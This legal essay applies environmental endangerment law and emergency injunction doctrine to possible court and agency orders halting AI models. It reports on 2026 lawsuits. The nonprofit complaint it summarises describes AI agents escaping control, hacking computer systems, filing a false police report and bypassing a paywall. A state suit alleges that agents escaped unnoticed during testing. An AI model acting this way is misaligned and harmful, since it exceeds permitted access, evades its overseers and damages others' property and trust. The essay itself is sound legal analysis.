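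The change took much longer than that. In October 1976 the appeals court affirmed a deadline of July 7, 1977, unless the parties settled their dispute over the site, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co*. State agencies had refused permits for the site Reserve wanted, and the company had to win them in state court. The Minnesota Supreme Court, in an opinion printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1978), gives the eventual federal deadline as April 15, 1980, almost six years after the trial judge ordered the discharge to stop overnight.

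As a precedent for emergency orders, *Reserve Mining* has the same limit as *Ethyl*. The statute used only the word "endangering," which the court thought implied less risk than "imminent and substantial endangerment." The court also found that Reserve was violating state air and water rules, so the injunction did not depend on danger alone. The court took its reasoning about risk from Judge Skelly Wright's dissent to a recent D.C. Circuit panel decision rejecting EPA's rule on leaded gasoline. The full D.C. Circuit then relied on *Reserve Mining* in *Ethyl*, so the two leading decisions partly support each other.

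A court could use the same compromise for an AI model that the public reaches through a company's servers, letting the service continue for a time while the developer reduces the danger. The compromise would make little sense for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### Two drinking-water orders

In July 1997, without a 139-day trial, EPA issued an order against Trinity American, which made polyurethane foam in Randolph County, North Carolina. The company had to test wells every 90 days in a wedge of land reaching three-quarters of a mile west-southwest of the plant, and pay for safe drinking water for anyone whose water exceeded federal limits. Trinity asked the Fourth Circuit to overturn the order. The court dismissed the petition in *Trinity American Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Motz, 1998), so the order stood.

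Several facts in the record connected the plant to its neighbors. Toxic chemicals had contaminated Trinity's well and one at the upholstery shop next door, and polluted groundwater extended beyond the property. One family's well, about 1,500 feet to the southwest, was too contaminated to drink from. Several of the same chemicals appeared at all three places. Shallow groundwater flowed west-southwest, toward about 100 homes that probably relied on wells. State officials had also repeatedly cited the company for dumping and mishandling waste.

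Trinity objected that nobody had shown that people were drinking contaminated water. Motz replied that the statute requires only an imminent likelihood that the public may drink it. Trinity also blamed other polluters, including a previous user of the land, but EPA did not have to rule them out because the statute covers anyone who "contributed to" the danger. Trinity also pointed out that the state had already sampled 79 of the roughly 100 wells. But the state had not followed EPA's methods, which account for seasonal changes in groundwater flow, and had left other wells untested.

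The court also declined to consider two government memoranda written after the order, one submitted by Trinity and the other by EPA. The rule against later evidence keeps an agency from repairing a weak order and a company from undoing a sound one.

EPA had less success in Lansing, Michigan, where ammonia from a fertilizer plant owned by W.R. Grace had reached an aquifer that supplied the city. Ammonia can interfere with the disinfection of drinking water and encourage bacterial growth. The local water utility had shut ten wells, which accounted for about 12 percent of the treatment plant's capacity, but it could still meet demand. EPA issued an emergency order in February 1999, then withdrew it while a technical team from the company, the utility and the two governments studied the problem. In July, EPA issued a second order, which required Grace to keep ammonia entering the treatment plant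 at or below 1.2 milligrams per liter and, by January 2003, to clean the part of the aquifer that fed the wells to the same level.

In *W.R. Grace & Co. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Ambro, 2001), the court vacated, or canceled, the order. EPA had written that a study by the team found 1.2 milligrams to be the most the plant could safely handle, but the record contained no such study. The team had started with a target of 1.0, plus or minus 0.2, and reported that the plant would meet its disinfection limits at 1.0, which did not show that a higher level would be unsafe. EPA's own earlier figures had been 1.75 and 0.5, and a consultant's report favoring a level stricter than 1.2 did not explain the choice of 1.2 either.

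EPA had also written that cleaning the aquifer was "the only way" to avoid the risk. But the team's draft report had described shutting the affected wells and drilling new ones elsewhere as effective. The final report made cleanup the main solution without adding facts to justify the change. Ambro suspected that the team had deferred to the utility, whose staff disliked the alternatives.

Judge Mansmann dissented. She thought EPA could adopt a figure reached through compromise, even if another figure later proved safe enough, and that judges should defer to the agency's scientific expertise. Her view would make emergency orders easier to defend, since an agency will rarely have time for a full study. But in this case EPA had attributed the 1.2 figure to research that nobody could find, rather than defending it as a cautious estimate.

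In North Carolina, EPA could use existing federal limits, and its order mainly required tests, with clean water only for people whose wells failed. In Michigan, EPA had no federal limit for ammonia to apply, and it ordered a long cleanup. The Third Circuit held that EPA had not explained why protecting people required the ammonia level it chose and that cleanup, but did not hold that Lansing's water was safe. An agency that told a developer to bring a model below some test score before release would need a similar explanation for the score.

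### Suits that failed for lack of evidence

Private plaintiffs cannot rely on a court's deference to an agency, and a high contamination reading may not be enough for them. In *Simsbury-Avon Pres. Soy, LLC, et al. v. Metacon Gun Club, Inc* (2009), the Second Circuit ruled against homeowners who had sued under RCRA over lead ammunition fired for many years at a nearby gun club's range in Simsbury, Connecticut. The site exceeded two state standards, but according to FindLaw's summary of the case, *Cordiano v. Metacon Gun Club, Inc* (2009), this was not enough to prevent judgment for the club without a trial. The homeowners still needed evidence that the lead posed a serious risk to someone or something. Boggs, in *Cordiano v. Metacon Gun Club, Inc*, describes the expert evidence about soil and water as conflicting and inconclusive.

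The same appeals court had found an endangerment in 1991 on lower readings. A landfill in Burlington, Vermont, was leaking into a cattail marsh. Lead in the surrounding test wells was generally below the drinking-water limit, and nobody had shown actual harm to the marsh. But, as EPA recounts, there was evidence that the leaking liquid was toxic to freshwater life, and an expert explained that such a marsh may show signs of stress only after a long delay. The plaintiffs had identified what was at risk and how the pollution would reach it, which mattered more than whether a reading exceeded a limit.

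A plaintiff can also lose because someone has already protected people from the contamination. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit ruled against landowners who had sued Black & Decker over polluted groundwater. The company had installed a sophisticated filtration system, so the landowners could not show an immediate serious threat to anyone using the water. Trinity tried the same defense a year later, because it was supplying bottled water to the family with the undrinkable well. Motz rejected the defense because bottled water neither cleaned the well nor protected the other households nearby.

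EPA also lost on this point in 1993, when it tried to recover from a polluter under Superfund the money it had spent on a new water system near a contaminated site in Texas. The Fifth Circuit refused because EPA had no evidence that anyone was drinking the contaminated water and had not tried to find out. This was a claim for money after the event, but it shows why the North Carolina order was easier to defend, because there the testing came first and only people with contaminated wells would get other water.

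Sometimes the evidence is missing because the defendant did not look for it. In the Penobscot case, regulators had told Mallinckrodt to study the mercury downriver. The trial judge found that the company had deliberately made only minimal efforts, according to the First Circuit's appeal opinion, *Maine Peoples v. Holtrachem* (2006). The court made it pay for the study, which was a moderate answer to the environmentalists' argument in *Reserve Mining*. Mallinckrodt did not have to prove that the river was safe, but it could no longer benefit from failing to investigate.

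| Kind of evidence | Where it was enough | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Measured exposure | Chemicals above federal limits in wells near the North Carolina foam plant supported an order to test more wells and supply water | Fiber counts at Silver Bay showed that fibers were present but not how many, and could not justify immediate closure |
| A pathway to people or wildlife | Groundwater flowing toward about 100 homes was enough without proof that anyone was drinking contaminated water; so was a leak into a Vermont marsh | Black & Decker's filters had removed the immediate threat; in Texas, EPA had no evidence that anyone drank the water |
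| Comparison with a benchmark | Federal drinking-water limits gave EPA a basis for deciding which North Carolina households needed other water | Lead above state standards did not save the Connecticut suit; EPA had no study behind its 1.2-milligram ammonia limit in Michigan |
| Expert judgment without proof of harm | A physician's concern about a known carcinogen supported a gradual end to Reserve's pollution; an expert's suspicion about mercury supported a study in Maine | The same concern did not support closing Reserve's plant overnight |

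## Asking a judge for an injunction

A judge can agree that an activity is dangerous and still refuse to stop it. Injunctions are discretionary, so the judge also considers how much the order would harm the defendant, whether it would help the plaintiff, and how it would affect everyone else. The endangerment statutes let EPA sue for an injunction, but courts have disagreed about whether the statutes also make an injunction easier to get. Plaintiffs who want to halt an AI model have a harder task, because no endangerment statute covers AI and they have to rely on more general laws.

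### The four-part test

The current federal test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The Navy was training off Southern California with sonar, which can injure and disturb marine mammals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The lower courts let the training continue on several conditions. The Navy challenged two of them, including a requirement to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the Supreme Court removed both.

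Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would be in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it later, as with a death. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm from plaintiffs with a strong legal case. Roberts thought this too lenient for an extraordinary remedy granted before trial.

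Roberts did not say how probable harm must be to count as "likely." He wrote that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any irreparable harm to the whales, so the Navy would have won whatever "likely" meant. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, noted that the Navy itself had predicted that the training would disturb marine mammals about 170,000 times. She argued that courts had sometimes granted injunctions on a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's legal case was very strong.

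*Winter* can make it hard to get an injunction against an unlikely catastrophe. Under *Ethyl*, a court can weigh probability and severity together, so a small chance of an enormous harm may count as a danger, but *Winter* makes likelihood a separate requirement. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that criminals will use a model to start an epidemic before the trial. That might well be an endangerment, but a judge applying *Winter* could refuse an injunction because the epidemic is not likely, without weighing how many people it would kill.

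### Whether an endangerment statute changes the test

In January 1980, a federal court in Indiana heard a suit under section 7003 of RCRA about two hazardous-waste storage sites. The government argued that proof of an imminent and substantial endangerment was enough for a preliminary injunction. The court disagreed, according to ELR's summary of the decision, *United States v. Midwest Solvent Recovery, Inc* (1980). The court held that section 7003 let it hear the case but did not change the usual requirements for an injunction, including irreparable harm. The government met those requirements anyway, and the court ordered the defendants to clean up one of the sites.

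The stricter test made no difference there, and it rarely will when toxic waste is already leaking toward people. It could have made a difference in *Mallinckrodt*, where the plaintiffs' expert only suspected harm.

The Third Circuit read the statutes more broadly two years later. Price's Landfill, near Atlantic City, had taken in about 9 million gallons of chemical waste in 1971 and 1972, in violation of its license. By 1981 the chemicals had ruined many private wells and were about to reach four of the city's public wells. The government asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the landfill's past and present owners to pay for a study of the pollution and for clean water for the affected homes. The district court found an imminent danger but refused the injunction, partly because it considered the request for study costs a claim for damages.

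In *United States v. Price* (1982), Judge Re rejected that reasoning. He reasoned that a study would be the first step in stopping the pollution, so paying for it would prevent harm rather than compensate for it. He also wrote that Congress had authorized injunctions under the waste and drinking-water laws "when there is but a risk of harm," which he called a more lenient standard than the traditional requirement of irreparable harm.

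The government still did not get its injunction. Re thought a court had to weigh the usual factors even under an endangerment statute, and several of them favored waiting. EPA had begun paying for a study, and New Jersey had extended its water mains. The government had since added 35 defendants, so an order against only the original ones might have been unfair, and it was unclear whether they could afford to comply. Re suggested that the quickest solution might have been for EPA to pay for the study and recover the money later. Because the government lost anyway, his remarks on the lenient standard did not decide the appeal, which makes them weaker as precedent.

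Courts may be able to reconcile *Price* with *Winter* by treating the risk itself as the harm. Congress wanted to protect people from endangerment as well as from illness, so a plaintiff could satisfy *Winter* by showing that people are likely to face a serious risk before trial. Under that reading, a one-in-twenty chance of an epidemic could be enough, provided the evidence showed that the chance was probably real. *Winter* did not involve an endangerment statute, and the Court did not consider this argument.

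### How clearly Congress has to speak

Congress can remove a judge's discretion to refuse an injunction. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam. But the Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardize an endangered species, and the Court held that judges could not weigh the dam's cost against that requirement. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the act, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished it.

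Four years after *Hill*, the Court refused to read the Clean Water Act the same way. During training off Vieques, Puerto Rico, the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea without the discharge permit the act required. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Court let the training continue while the Navy applied for a permit. It reasoned that only an injunction could have saved the snail darter, whereas other remedies could bring the Navy into compliance. The trial judge had also found that the bombs were not harming water quality. The Court said it would not lightly assume that Congress meant to limit judges' traditional discretion.

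*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) applied the same principle to an agency's request for a preliminary injunction. Starbucks had fired several workers who were trying to organize a union at a store in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board wanted the company to rehire them while the board considered the case. The labor statute lets courts grant any temporary relief they consider "just and proper." Some courts had read this as requiring only that the board have reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that the board had to meet the same four-part test as other plaintiffs, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

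EPA would find it harder to rely on *Price* after *McKinney*. The *Price* court drew its lenient standard partly from congressional committee reports, and a court today would probably look for the standard in the statute's text. Section 7003 allows a court to order whatever "may be necessary," which is about as general as "just and proper." EPA could respond that the phrase "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" already sets how much danger is enough. Superfund's text is less helpful to EPA because it requires courts to consider "the public interest and the equities of the case."

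### The suit against five AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities, asking a state court in San Francisco to freeze the development of frontier models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best system on the day of the complaint. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

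Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. It then gives four more examples of AI agents acting without human control. One tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and another got into an Australian government healthcare database. A third sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a fourth bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

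The complaint also relies on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity."

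California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets courts enjoin them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems despite the risk of catastrophe
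- deploying systems that break into other people's computers
- deploying systems that their developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs do not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and none appears to have done so since. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so the first responses may not be due until mid-December.

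### Whether the nonprofits can sue

Private plaintiffs need standing, a personal stake in the case. Since 2004, when voters passed Proposition 64, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement. The nonprofits instead claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with AI's dangers, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

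This argument has a real chance under California law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court held that this staff time could count as a loss if the policy threatened the association's mission and the time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit. The AI companies could answer that The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn about AI, so it has diverted no resources. Irreplaceable says it moved resources away from other work, which is closer to what the doctors' association did.

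The same argument would be weaker in federal court. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a suit by medical groups opposed to an abortion drug, holding that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that an individual suing OpenAI also lacked standing. Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, alleged harm to the state's economy, culture and democracy, and wanted OpenAI's products kept out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt describes this as a pause and says the measures should include restoring OpenAI's earlier promise to spend 20 percent of its resources on safety research. The court allowed Hunt to amend four of the five claims, including public nuisance.

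The companies might still prefer a federal judge, but moving the case would be difficult. The nonprofits are suing under state law. Defendants generally cannot move such a case to federal court just because the parties come from different states if one of the defendants is based in the state where the suit was filed, and several of these companies have their headquarters in California. Even if they found another reason to move it, a federal court that decided the nonprofits lacked standing would normally have to send the case back to state court, where the state's looser standing rule would apply.

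### Whether the companies have broken a law

A plaintiff can prove an "unlawful" practice under California's statute by showing that a company broke another law. The main candidate here is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms the health or property of many people. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the plaintiffs base this claim on past incidents and possible future harm.

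Environmental groups have combined the same two theories before. Several sued ExxonMobil, arguing that it made plastic polymers and promoted them for single use by suggesting they were disposable. In an Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss (2025), a federal judge in Northern California dismissed part of the case and let part continue.

The plaintiffs' best nuisance precedent may be a case about lead paint. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The paint had left the companies' control decades earlier, which helps answer the objection that a developer is not responsible for what happens after a release. But the plaintiffs were cities and counties, doctors had long known that lead paint poisoned children, and the court ordered the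 companies to pay for inspections and cleanup, not to stop developing a product.

The hacking incidents are the easiest part of the AI complaint to fit into nuisance law, because they have already happened and they interfered with other people's property. OpenAI and Anthropic could not blame the agents, because a California law in force since January 2026 prevents a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiffs would still have to prove causation for each company. The agents in the five incidents at the start of the complaint all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The complaint adds that several companies were investigating thousands of similar events, but Google, Meta and SpaceX could each ask for evidence about their own models.

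The development of superintelligence is harder to call a nuisance, because no one has built it yet. Hetzscholdt (2026) argues in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Engineers manage some complex systems without fully understanding them, and the defendants will probably make the same point. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI did not notice its agents' escape in July.

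The companies' strongest legal argument may be that legislators should make the decision. California courts can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to make complex economic policy. The state has also legislated on this risk. Its 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them keep building the models. The companies could argue that a judge should not add a ban that lawmakers left out.

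The plaintiffs could respond that a legislature does not approve of everything it fails to prohibit, and that judges developed nuisance law to deal with dangers no statute had covered. This is a reasonable defense of bringing the case, but a less convincing defense of the freeze, which would set national policy for an entire industry without a hearing before any legislature or agency. Hunt's complaint had a similar weakness. It described Congress's failure to pass AI safety laws and Hunt's own unsuccessful attempts to get a bill introduced in Hawaii, according to records from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. Hunt gave this as a reason for the court to act, but a judge could as easily take it as a sign that legislators had chosen not to act.

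### Whether a judge would order the freeze

*Winter* does not bind a California court applying state law. California judges deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. This test is closer to the approach *Winter* rejected, which gives the nonprofits another reason to stay in state court. A very severe harm could count for more there, although the nonprofits would still need a plausible legal case.

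Whether Amodei's 25 percent estimate is high enough could depend on which test the judge applies. A one-in-four chance of catastrophe would easily be a "reasonable prospect" of serious harm, the phrase the First Circuit used in *Mallinckrodt*, but it might not be "likely" under *Winter*. The estimate also covers AI's whole future, while a judge considering a preliminary injunction would need to know what might happen in the year or two before trial. It is also one person's estimate, and Amodei did not say how much of the risk came from Anthropic or from any particular model. Some of the other quotations are weaker evidence still. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he wrote that in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

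The requested order also doesn't match the incidents. The freeze would apply only to systems more capable than those the companies had on November 12, so the models that had already hacked into computers could stay in use. The plaintiffs could say they want to stop the danger from growing, and the complaint argues that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be." But then the order would depend mostly on predictions about future models, for which the plaintiffs have the least evidence.

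Judge Wilkey's objection in *Ethyl* also arises here. The freeze would bind only the companies in the suit. Other developers, including the Chinese companies that publish open weights, could continue, and some users would switch to their models. The plaintiffs would need to show that stopping these companies would reduce the danger, though not that it would remove all of it.

A court order has an antitrust advantage over a voluntary slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users allege that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX broke antitrust law by jointly promising to slow down. If a judge ordered the companies to slow down over their objections, they would be obeying the court rather than making a deal with one another.

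A wrongful freeze would do great harm. In *Reserve Mining*, the appeals court considered the loss of about 3,000 jobs reason enough not to close a plant overnight. The AI companies could point to lost revenue, delayed medical research and the advantage to foreign competitors, and the federal government might support them on national security grounds, which were decisive in *Winter*. California also requires private plaintiffs who obtain a preliminary injunction to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the court later decides the order was a mistake. The judge sets the amount, but a bond that covered even a small part of these companies' losses could be more than four nonprofits can afford.

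The freeze would also be hard to word. A court can punish disobedience only if the order makes clear what it forbids, and "more capable" could mean several things. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or equally capable but much cheaper to run. The plaintiffs could propose maximum scores on a set of tests, but they would have to justify each one.

Without a preliminary injunction, the companies can keep releasing models until the case ends. If the plaintiffs won in 2029, the order they have requested would require the companies to withdraw three years of models, but it could not recall any whose weights the companies had published.

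### What the states are asking for

State governments have also gone to court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public through its testing. The complaint, filed in the same San Francisco court, relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a statute that lets public officers sue to end a nuisance. Unlike the nonprofits, the attorney general does not have to post a bond or show lost money or property.

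The attorney general's case is also much narrower. It focuses on one company's conduct in one incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which the state says lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. If the state proves this, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test systems properly and monitor them, without deciding whether superintelligence will destroy humanity. It would be fairly easy to check whether OpenAI had obeyed.

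In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's deceptive practices law, and asked the court to end what the state called a dangerous public nuisance. The suit concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. In September the state also asked the judge, in the same case, to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled.

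After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The training therefore stopped, at least for a time, without Florida obtaining an order. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the timing alone does not prove it. OpenAI could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough to resume, whereas under an injunction it would have to satisfy the judge.

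Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Tuoi Tre News reports that the states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This could have much the same effect as the nonprofits' freeze, though it sounds more moderate, because researchers have no accepted way to prove that a model is aligned. Reserve, by contrast, could check its compliance against Minnesota's air rules.

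Florida's demand for outside oversight is more practical. An independent tester can examine a model before the company trains a larger one, and the judge can extend or lift the restriction based on the results. The reasoning in *Price* suggests that a judge could also make the developer pay for those tests before trial.

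## Agency orders issued before any hearing

Congress lets agencies issue unilateral orders, which a company must obey before any hearing, mainly for dangers that could cause harm while the parties prepare for one. An unnecessary order costs the company money, but people may get hurt if the agency waits and the danger is real.

### When the hearing can come afterward

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice and a hearing before the loss. Courts decide how much procedure is enough with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had cut off a man's disability benefits without first holding a full hearing. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how often the existing procedure leads to mistakes, whether more procedure would prevent them, and how much cost or delay it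 would impose on the government. Eldridge lost because he could submit written evidence beforehand and have a full hearing later.

The Supreme Court had already applied similar reasoning to products. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had seized shipments of a food supplement eleven times because they thought its sales booklet misled customers. Although nobody claimed the supplement was harmful, the Court held that the company had no right to a hearing before the seizures, since it could contest each one in court afterward. But the Court limited this reasoning to cases "where only property rights are concerned," which could matter if judges treat the release of a model as speech.

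*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer precedent for an emergency stop. A 1977 law required federal inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the power, partly because mine owners could get a quick review. The government had to answer an owner's request for temporary relief within five days, and the order lapsed after thirty days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. The law defined imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. The Court thought this definition was more specific than other emergency standards it had accepted.

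An AI law with a similar definition and similar deadlines would therefore have good support, but one that let an agency halt a model indefinitely without ever holding a hearing would have very little.

### A section 303 order step by step

Suppose a factory is releasing a gas that seems to be making its neighbors ill. EPA needs evidence before it can use section 303 of the Clean Air Act, but EPA (1999) advises its staff in guidance that they never need a formal risk assessment. Witness statements, medical reports or an expert's opinion may be enough. A single report from the federal agency that studies toxic substances may also be enough if it describes a public health threat from that factory.

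EPA then contacts the state and local authorities and tries to confirm its information, but it does not need their consent to act. Before 1990, EPA could act only if those authorities had failed to act. Congress removed that condition because it could delay a federal response.

Next, EPA must decide whether a lawsuit would protect people quickly enough. If it would, EPA must sue. If not, EPA can issue its own order stating the facts, the legal basis, what the factory must do and by when. The order can require new equipment, limit production or close the factory. When time is short, staff can record their reasons in a brief memorandum and add the detail later. They should let the company comment on the order and discuss it, unless the delay could cause harm.

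The order binds the company as soon as EPA issues it. An order issued on March 1 would lapse on April 30 unless EPA sued by then, in which case it would last until May 14, or longer if the court allowed. If the government can't sue in time, staff should, under the guidance, ask the company for a written agreement that pauses the deadline, but a company that wants to reopen has little reason to sign one.

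So EPA can keep a factory shut for about ten weeks before it has to convince a judge. After that it needs an injunction, and the company can argue that *Winter*'s four-part test applies, but EPA will have had those weeks to collect evidence. An agency with the same power over AI could use the time to test a model. However, competitors might overtake the developer's model before the order ended.

### General Electric's challenge to Superfund orders

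Superfund orders have no time limit. General Electric had received at least 68 by the time the courts ruled on its claim that the whole system of orders was unconstitutional.

Tatel (2010), in *Gen. Electric Co. v. Jackson*, explains that a company that receives an order can either do the cleanup and then ask EPA for its money back, or refuse and wait for EPA to sue. If the company refuses without a good reason, a judge may fine it up to $37,500 a day, or about $13.7 million a year. If EPA has done the cleanup itself, the judge may add punitive damages of up to three times the cost. The company cannot go to court first, because section 113(h) of the statute bars judges from reviewing an order until the company has finished the work or EPA has sued.

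GE called this a Hobson's choice. It argued that the penalties were so large that companies had to obey and spend heavily before any neutral person had heard their side. It added that investors punish companies that refuse. In the trial court's decision, *General Electric Co. v. Browner*, Bates (2009) discusses an estimate by GE's expert that refusing would reduce a company's market value by $76.4 million on average. Complying cost about $4 million. Bates thought the $76.4 million estimate was too high, partly because it assumed that EPA would wait as long as the law allowed before suing. But he accepted that refusing would do some damage to a company's share price and brand.

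GE relied on *Ex parte Young* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that penalties may not be so large that they frighten people out of going to court. The D.C. Circuit (2010) did not think Superfund's penalties had that effect, because a company pays only if a judge finds that the order was proper and that the company willfully disobeyed it without sufficient cause. Even then, the judge can decide against a penalty. The judge also decides, without deferring to EPA, whether the company is responsible for the site. The court concluded that a company can refuse to comply and get a hearing before it spends anything.

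The court gave a different answer on market losses. These came from investors' reactions to the order, and the Constitution does not guarantee a company its reputation or its share price. The court relied mainly on a case in which police had put a man's photograph on a flyer of "Active Shoplifters," and the Supreme Court had held that damage to his reputation alone did not entitle him to due process.

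The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported GE, objects that the decision forces companies into expensive litigation to get a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. The record gives this objection some support, since only 189 of the 5,422 recipients that GE's expert examined (3.5 percent) had refused to comply. Companies may have been afraid to refuse, as GE argued, or EPA may usually have sent its orders to the right companies. Bates found errors in three of the 68 orders that GE itself had received, which suggests that EPA was usually right, although GE had not been able to test most of the orders in court.

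GE's case is a poor guide to emergencies. Both sides agreed that EPA does not use these orders in true emergencies, when it cleans up the site itself and sends the bill later. On average, EPA had known about a site for eight years before issuing an order. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether an emergency would justify an order that gave a company no chance of a hearing beforehand.

When a company refuses to clean up a site, the waste mostly stays where it is until the hearing, but a developer that refused an order not to publish a model's weights would publish them before a hearing could prevent it. An AI law would have to make developers obey first, so it would need a quick hearing afterward, like the one in *Hodel*. Courts would also be more likely to require due process for the developer's loss, because the order itself would stop the developer from selling its product.

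### Suing before the agency does

Two years after GE lost, an Idaho couple won the right to early review under a different statute. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled part of a small lot near Priest Lake with dirt and rock so they could build a house. In 2007, EPA told them that the lot contained wetlands protected by the Clean Water Act and ordered them to restore it. EPA denied them a hearing. They could wait for the agency to sue, but according to the government, they could owe up to $75,000 for each day they waited.

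In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Sacketts could sue at once under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The Court relied on the statutes and did not decide what due process required. The Clean Water Act had no clause barring early review, as Superfund does in section 113(h), so Congress can apparently still prevent such review if it says so clearly. The Clean Air Act has no such clause for section 303 orders either. In its 1999 guidance, EPA assumed that companies could not challenge those orders until it enforced them, which is doubtful after *Sackett*.

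An early right to sue does not guarantee an early result. The Sacketts' dispute with EPA went on until 2023, when the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not cover their land. A lawsuit also does not automatically suspend an order, so a developer would have to persuade a judge to lift it while the case continued. The five-day deadline in *Hodel* would probably help an AI company more than a right to sue with no deadline for an answer.

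### Suspending a pesticide

EPA's power over pesticides is the closest environmental parallel to a power over AI releases, because it covers a product that one company makes and customers use in many places. But a pesticide's maker has to show that it is safe enough before EPA registers it, and keeps that burden for as long as the registration lasts, so EPA has a file of safety studies before any emergency arises. An agency trying to stop an AI model might have only what the developer had chosen to publish.

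EPA ends a registration through a cancellation proceeding, which it expected in 2024 to take at least 18 months if the maker demanded a hearing. It can suspend the registration in the meantime if there is an "imminent hazard," meaning that the risks of continued use during the proceeding would probably outweigh the benefits. In an ordinary suspension, the maker has five days to request an expedited hearing, and sales can continue until EPA decides. In an emergency, EPA suspends the registration immediately and holds any hearing afterward.

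The pesticide law does not define "emergency." In *Dow v. Blum* (1979), a federal court in Michigan ruled that EPA could skip a suspension hearing only if there was a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months the hearing would take. The Federal Register notice of the 2024 weedkiller order uses the same approach.

An AI law could borrow this definition. If an ordinary hearing took four months, the agency would have to show that serious harm was likely within those months. For open weights, the test would have to be whether the developer was likely to publish the weights within that time, even if the harm would come later.

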